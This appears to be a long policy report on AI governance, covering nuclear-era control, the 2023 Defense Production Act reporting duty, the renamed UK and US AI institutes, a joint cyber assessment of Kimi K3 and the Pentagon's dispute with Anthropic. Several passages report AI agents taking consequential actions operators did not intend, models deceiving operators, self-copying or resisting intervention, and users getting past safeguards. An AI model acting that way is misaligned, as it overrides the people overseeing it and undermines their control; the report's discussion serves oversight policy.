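Regulators also benefited from technical skill inside the government. The AEC had built and run reactors before any company did, so its staff could quickly write rules on radiation, fissionable material and the training of operators. A new civilian agency with no laboratories would have depended on the industry for nearly everything it knew. The AEC's most damaging critics were mostly scientists whose research it had paid for, and it often treated them as a nuisance when they found its mistakes.

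### A threat to one nation or to humanity

The bomb also threatened people outside the United States, and in 1946 the American government briefly proposed to treat it as a threat to all countries. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied that proposal in his 2022 University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023).

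Sears uses securitization theory to compare treating a technology as a threat to the nation with treating it as a threat to humanity. The first leads a government to try to stay ahead of its rivals, keep its secrets and deter attack. The second gives it reason to accept limits on itself and share control with those rivals. Sears finds that the national framing usually prevails when great powers compete, because they fear each other more than the technology. He thinks the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe.

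*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the proposal for international control of atomic energy changed. In March 1946 a group of experts including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted what became the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not work, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed.

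Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan that June, toughened it by adding swift punishment for violators and removing the veto that the Soviet Union could have used to block that punishment. The plan also required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that shifted the first large risk to the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs within three months. His plan also kept the veto.

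Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, with its secrecy rules, in the middle of these talks. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and by 1959 the world's arsenals held more than 10,000.

A different framing probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a journal article that builds on Sears, argues that people disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity, and that by the time they agreed it did, governments had come to rely on it. In a summary of the article, its author says that Truman was only half persuaded of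 the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

Another explanation, from *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, is that leaders in a world of sovereign states tend to convince themselves that humanity can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely, because the alternative would mean giving up sovereignty.

The ban on biological weapons is a partial exception to Sears's pattern, and he counts it as a case where concern for humanity had some success. But the United States had already given up such weapons for national security reasons. The two framings can therefore support the same policy when a weapon is of little use to its owner, but they conflict when a technology offers an advantage, as the bomb did in 1946 and as many officials think AI does now.

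### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often say the two technologies are too different. Hatz answers that differences can be instructive because they show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The table lists the main differences, most of which Zaidi and Dafoe also list.

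| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private firms |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Wide, and growing |
| What inspectors can track | Ore, plants and fissionable material | Chips and data centres, but not every copy of a model |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Experts disagree about the gravest risks |
| Military value of having more | Levels off once a state can reliably strike back | No obvious limit |

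The AEC's conflict of interest could arise with any technology, regardless of these differences. An agency that wants a technology to succeed, whether for profit or for national strength, has a reason to play down its dangers, and secrecy makes that easier.

The Commission's method of control would be much harder to copy. Congress could take ownership of all fissionable material in 1946 because almost nobody outside the government had any or needed it. A government that took over frontier models would seize existing businesses and cut off customers who use the models for ordinary work.

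Some of the works Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects and come from few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little about models that already exist. Once people have copied a model's weights around the world, a government cannot take them back the way the AEC could take back uranium from a careless laboratory.

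## The 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to create the first US federal duty aimed at frontier models, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order only required the models' developers to answer questions, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had owned the dangerous material it regulated. The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months.

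### A law for wartime industry

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, shortly after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) traces the Act to the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. At first the president could use it to requisition property, ration consumer goods and fix wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. The surviving parts let the president put defence orders ahead of private ones and pay companies to expand production, among other powers.

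All of these powers serve the "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy work. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act to obtain ventilators and baby formula, and the Pentagon later threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that a law for mobilising industry in war has become a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

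The reporting duty appears to rest on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president collect information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip controls, normally uses this power to survey industries that matter for defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bureau had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

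Biden needed a statute because an executive order cannot bind private companies by itself. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the president must rely on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Congress had passed no AI safety law, and in June 2026 two of its members were still asking for comments on a draft AI bill, according to Haug Partners, another law firm. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act already let the government require companies to answer questions, so Commerce could send developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order.

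### What developers had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applies the duty to companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still meets the definition.

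Nobody can confidently apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is about 318 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. An official reportedly said the administration had chosen the figure to exclude existing models but cover the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

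Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at this speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

Developers had to report on three subjects:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
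- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them from theft;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the developer had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, developers had to report any results they had on biological weapons and on a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, and copy itself.

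This list is broader than one might expect from a defence statute, since a model that copies itself or deceives its developer is dangerous even if no hostile state is involved. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, and its reporting section gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid a release.

Computing power was also a rough measure of a model's danger, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with less computing power. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just below the threshold, the way Nvidia had designed chips to fall just outside the export controls.

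### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September, Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to replace its one-off survey with permanent quarterly reporting, and gave the public a month to comment. Every quarter, a company would have to say whether it planned to pass a threshold in the next six months. A developer planning a large training run for September, for example, would have to include it in its 15 April notice. Commerce would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have another 14 days to supply missing information and seven to clarify unclear answers. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

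The reporting burden was small. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies, all of them rich, passed the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The duty covered only Americans and people or companies in the United States, and it did not block trade, so other governments had little reason to complain to the WTO.

Commerce had to justify the rule under the Defense Production Act, which changed the duty's apparent purpose. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, and that the defence industry would have to build the most capable models into its products to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and whether an enemy could disable them. Commerce raised the danger that foreign adversaries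 or terrorists might use the models to make weapons only after making this case. It even said that the companies' answers would help it decide whether to *stimulate* the development of these models.

The legal reasoning may have been sound, but it made a safety rule look like research for arms procurement. A Chinese official could reasonably have read it as a plan for putting frontier models into American weapons. A product safety law would not have required Commerce to make this argument.

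The Act also kept the results secret. It forbids officials to publish what companies tell them unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protected trade secrets and security details that a thief could use. But Bullock and colleagues found that by July 2024 the government had published almost nothing about the reporting requirements beyond the order itself. The public learned from officials' remarks and social media posts that reporting had begun. Outside researchers could read the reporting thresholds but could not check whether the tests were any good.

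### Production or regulation?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups argued that the duty was unlawful. Mehra (2025) sets out the case at length in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra argues that presidents had used the Act to increase the supply of things such as weapons, minerals or vaccines, whereas Biden wanted information about a product that was not scarce, and that the order also covered discrimination and lost jobs, which have no direct link to defence. Mehra thinks courts might demand a clear "nexus" between the duty and the purpose of the Act. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has handed over decisions of great economic or political significance.

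Bullock and colleagues, of the Institute for Law & AI, find such arguments weak. Even without an emergency, Section 705 lets the president collect whatever information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. They also argue that a law about production can cover safety, because testing is part of making a sophisticated product. In 2018 the Commerce Department used the same power to survey suppliers of the C-17, a military transport plane, and spent more than ten pages of its report on their physical and computer security.

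The wording of the Act supports Bullock and colleagues. Several of the aims that Mehra finds too remote, such as labelling AI content and preventing discrimination, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The reporting section itself covered training, theft and dangerous capabilities.

The critics' objection to how long the duty would last is stronger. Earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment, while this duty would continue indefinitely. Bullock and colleagues concede that this was unusual. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and President Trump revoked the order before a court ruled on the question.

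Mehra would accept a narrower duty. She thinks a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, and that judges would probably defer to the president. The president would have to identify specific threats and tie the duty to concrete defence needs. These limits would make the rule easier to defend in court, but it would probably no longer cover whether a model might escape its developer's control.

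### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order was titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could end it without Congress.

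The proposed rule did not preserve the reporting duty, because Commerce had not made it final. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal two months before the revocation. Revoking the order ended the instruction to collect the reports and left no mandatory federal reporting for frontier models. The government kept the information companies had already reported. In June 2026, the Trump administration returned to the subject in Executive Order 14409, which made disclosure by developers voluntary.

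The government still has the power to demand such reports. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, Newsroom America reports. A future president could send AI developers a new list of questions almost as quickly as Biden did, if Congress keeps renewing the Act. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which describes a bill to extend them for five years. The government was still using the Act on 8 October, when it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

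### The national security case

A new law could make a reporting duty harder to revoke and give officials power to act on what they learn. Ortega (2025) proposes such a law in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the public can use the model without endangering national security. The idea comes from the safety case, which makes the same kind of argument about safety in general. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat", and divides it into narrower ones, such as "the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws". Each narrow claim needs evidence,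 such as test results.

Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a user gets past the safeguards and the model helps him find a serious flaw in a power station's software. The developer would have to report this even if the user never attacked anything, because it undermines the claim about cyber threats. The definition includes near misses, which air accident investigators also study.

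Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) describes what might follow if someone used a model to help create a biological weapon. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would bring together government experts on AI, bioweapons and pandemics to contain the threat. It could demand documents and access to the model to find out how the user got past the safeguards. It could then order AI developers to improve the filters meant to block such requests.

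| | The 2023 duty | Ortega's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute already in force | A new law |
| What triggers a report | Computing power | An event that weakens a claim |
| When | Each quarter, starting before training (proposed rule) | Within 24 hours of discovery, after public release |
| What officials can do | Ask more questions | Investigate, contain the harm and order changes |

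The two designs cover different stages of a model's life, so a government could use both. The 2023 duty would have required companies to tell officials what they were about to train, but not to report promptly when a released model turned out to be dangerous. Ortega's regime would require those prompt reports but not advance notice of training. It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, though he says developers could write cases for those too.

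A weakness of Ortega's definition of an incident is that it depends on what the developer chose to claim. A company that claims only that its model cannot help *amateurs* make a biological weapon has nothing to report when the model helps a trained biologist make one. Officials would need to prescribe minimum claims or reject a case that claims too little. Ortega leaves open which threats a case should cover, and his outline does not include government approval before release.

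The national security justification gave Biden's duty a legal basis and a quick start. Ortega's proposal would still have to pass Congress, so the justification would not speed it up, but it does keep the regime narrow. He wants to cover only the most extreme threats, those that could kill thousands of people in a short time, and to put little burden on developers whose models pose none. That could make the law easier to pass, but it would also leave out everyday harms such as fraud, however many people they affected.

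Little else in the proposal depends on the national security label. Ortega borrows much of his design from civilian safety bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the agencies that investigate air accidents and regulate airlines. A legislature could require safety cases and 24-hour reports under an ordinary safety law and include the harms he leaves out. It would probably still want to keep some reports secret, since a description of how someone got a model to help with a weapon could teach others to do the same.

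## The UK and US AI safety institutes after their change of name

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the reporting duty ended but the US AI Safety Institute stayed open. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency that was to write the guidance on testing. The British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test frontier models and do research but don't make rules, so the question is whether the new names changed which dangers they study.

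### The original scope

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government launched the UK institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for tests:

- dual-use capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon;
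- societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions;
- the security of the system itself, for example how easily an attacker can get around its safeguards;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist their attempts to intervene.

Security was part of the plan from the beginning. The paper stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope", and argued that only governments could run tests that required very sensitive knowledge. But safety also included ordinary social harm. MPs asked Matt Clifford, who had worked on the AI summit where Sunak launched the institute, whether unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," he replied, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

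The institute would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. By February 2024 it had two dozen researchers and 22 partner organisations, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024).

### What the two governments announced

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. It says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's description fits three of the institute's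 four original priorities, but not the fourth, societal impacts.

Kyle still raised the risk of loss of control ten days later, when he told Parliament that dangers might come not only from people misusing AI but "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The American announcement was more hostile to the idea of AI safety. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He objected to restricting American companies on security grounds but still justified testing their models that way.

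CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. That wording favours dangers that tests can already reveal over loss of control, where experts disagree about the evidence. CAISI would also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden flaws in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It therefore has to look for dangers in American products while defending them against foreign regulators. This conflict was sharper at the Atomic Energy Commission because it also issued licences.

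| | UK plan, 2023 | UK announcement, February 2025 | US announcement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned, but Kyle raised it ten days later | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a listed priority | Added | Not mentioned |
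| Hidden flaws in adversaries' models | Not a listed priority | Not mentioned | Added |

Kyle and Lutnick did not need a vote to make these changes. Neither announcement gave a budget or staffing figure, so the two bodies' later actions are the best evidence of whether their work changed.

### Loss of control under a security label

The UK's AI Security Institute did a great deal of work on cyberattacks. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's statement to Parliament, cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute also found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

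The institute also studied subjects other than attacks. It published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, a subject the 2023 plan had listed under societal impacts. It also kept working on loss of control. Narayan described several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, left to work on a task for hours or days, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had each reported such incidents.

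In late November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain". AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors thought self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

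Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on AI when Britain hosts their summit in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The security body's warning gave the prime minister a reason to seek an international agreement, although he does not have one yet. From Sears's research on the atomic bomb, one would expect such a body to recommend staying ahead of rivals instead.

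The government also kept the institute out of the Ministry of Defence. In July 2026 it moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The AI Safety Institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" (*About us*), while the renamed AI Security Institute aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

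### Testing agreements and who gets access

In August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let officials test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, but the announcement did not name the models or give results.

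Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester learns little about whether it could write one, and a criminal might find a way around the refusal. Experts from across the government can take part in the testing through a taskforce on AI and national security.

The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings. In June 2025 Lutnick had assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so the work became more secretive within a year, even before Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency a role. Some tests need to stay secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials withhold only those.

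The UK institute depends on goodwill for access to models because it has no legal power to make companies share them, and giving it that power would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted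 a model to the UK institute.

The White House dropped its request after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. Changing its name had evidently not secured the British institute's access. If anything, a government that regards frontier models as security assets has more reason to make even close allies wait.

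### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The two bodies can still work together quickly. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July (CAISI 2026).

One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, scored 24%. The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

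| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once it had access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for an attacker to find.

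Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The comparison therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. This matters less for Kimi K3, because anyone who downloads its weights can try to remove its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone, but they still conclude that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing.

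The assessment was a good piece of public work because it provided numbers, methods and caveats a week after the release and before the weights were due. But it covered only cyberattacks. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics, and concluded that it lagged behind the leading American models. Results like these help officials judge a rival's progress, but they are not much use to a hospital or an employer that wants to know whether a model treats people fairly.

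### Did the new label save the institutes?

The institutes may have survived because ministers could present them as security bodies. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order but kept his testing institute and signed up three more developers.

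This is plausible for the United States, though nobody knows whether Lutnick would otherwise have closed the institute. The name he chose includes "standards and innovation" but neither "safety" nor "security". The institute's listed duties are mostly about security, but the words "standards and innovation" may have helped just as much to make it acceptable.

There is less reason to think the change of name saved the institute in Britain, because the government had shown no sign of wanting to close it. The government may have wanted to please Washington. Fortune (2025) compares Kyle's announcement with a speech in Paris days earlier, in which Vice President JD Vance warned against too much caution about AI.

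Carvao (2025) argues that the American change was more than cosmetic and marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. He and MacKenzie could both be right, because the testing continued but officials now want the results partly to see who is ahead.

### Harms without an attacker

Critics in Britain were more worried about what the institute would stop doing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, as saying he was "deeply concerned". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, and warned that such systems have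 their own security weaknesses.

Most of the harms that the government removed under the security label had no attacker. A recruitment model, for example, can mark down women without anyone intending harm, so there is no criminal or foreign state to defend against. Loss of control has no human attacker either, but it fits the language of security more easily because the model itself can be treated as the adversary. The change did not exclude harms to individuals in general, since the government added fraud and child sexual abuse.

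Leaving bias to others is reasonably defensible, because a small team has to choose what to work on. The founding paper said the institute should avoid duplicating existing work, and named several organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, that already studied AI's effects on society. But those organisations do not necessarily get to examine models before release, and the 2025 press release did not say who would take over the work.

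### Security as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that politicians and AI companies often invoke national security to prevent regulation. Their argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rivals, because losing the race would be worse than any harm the rules might prevent.

Abiri takes part of his evidence from the comments companies sent the US government in March 2025, at its request, on its planned AI strategy. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. Abiri also cites a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that did not become law. Supporters said America would lose the AI race to China without the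 ban.

Abiri also disputes three assumptions behind the argument: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that being ahead without rules makes a country safer. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up safety for a very short advantage. He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that weaker oversight would threaten national security by making it easier for hostile groups to get help with biological weapons.

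His first reply is persuasive, though the Kimi K3 results suggest that a lead on the hardest cyber tasks can still be large. His second is less persuasive, because much of the research on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental standards rather than AI.

The submissions show that companies use fear of China when they lobby. That doesn't mean people use security language mainly to resist rules, since Biden used a defence statute to impose a reporting duty and the chip controls cost American companies sales. But the later behaviour of OpenAI and Google is consistent with Abiri's suspicion, as both accept voluntary security testing by CAISI while warning that binding rules could make America lose the race. Lutnick made the opposite complaint, that officials had used security as a pretext for regulation, so people can evidently invoke national security on either side.

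### What official texts mean by safety

Governments may also use the same word for different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) studied official AI texts from the United States, the EU and China from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. It measured which terms appear near each other, whereas Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had counted security words.

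They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. For example, two terms that each appear in 10% of windows, and together in 5%, score about 0.54.

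Guo and Zhang linked the associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction. A term's degree centrality measures how many other terms it connects to. Its eigenvector centrality gives more weight to connections with well-connected terms, and Guo and Zhang used it to find the procedures or sectors through which a government acts.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
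| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Terms closest to "safety", by NPMI | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of society's infrastructure. They think international talks fail more because governments are regulating different things under the name "AI" than because they disagree about values.

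The American result warrants some caution because one of the texts, Biden's order, is no longer in force, and the prominence of education and employment hardly matches CAISI's list of cyberattacks and weapons. The method also cannot detect a rule's legal basis. Biden's reporting duty rested on a defence statute, yet "security" is not among the five terms closest to "safety" in the American texts.

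The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the distinction that caused the argument in Britain is hard to express in Chinese. A Chinese official who hears that a British "security" institute has tested a Chinese model will learn more from the test than from the institute's name. The Kimi K3 assessment at least gave all sides something specific to discuss, namely how many steps a model could complete in an attack on a simulated network.

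## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The American and British testing institutes stayed outside their countries' defence departments. But in early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. The dispute tests the worry about military capture, because a defence body used a security power against a developer's safety limits. Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the department acted lawfully.

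### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing these limits.

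In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. In the memo's section on responsible AI, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

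Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "radical left, woke company" on social media. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

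### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress wrote this power to address a different danger. In 2010 it worried that an enemy might tamper with the computer equipment the military was buying from all over the world. The resulting statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system through its products. The department's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A typical target would be a foreign company that might hide malicious code in a router.

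Such suppliers rarely have a right to a hearing in the United States, so the statute skips the usual procedure for banning a contractor. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The department's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a similar power in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and the rest in a trial court in California.

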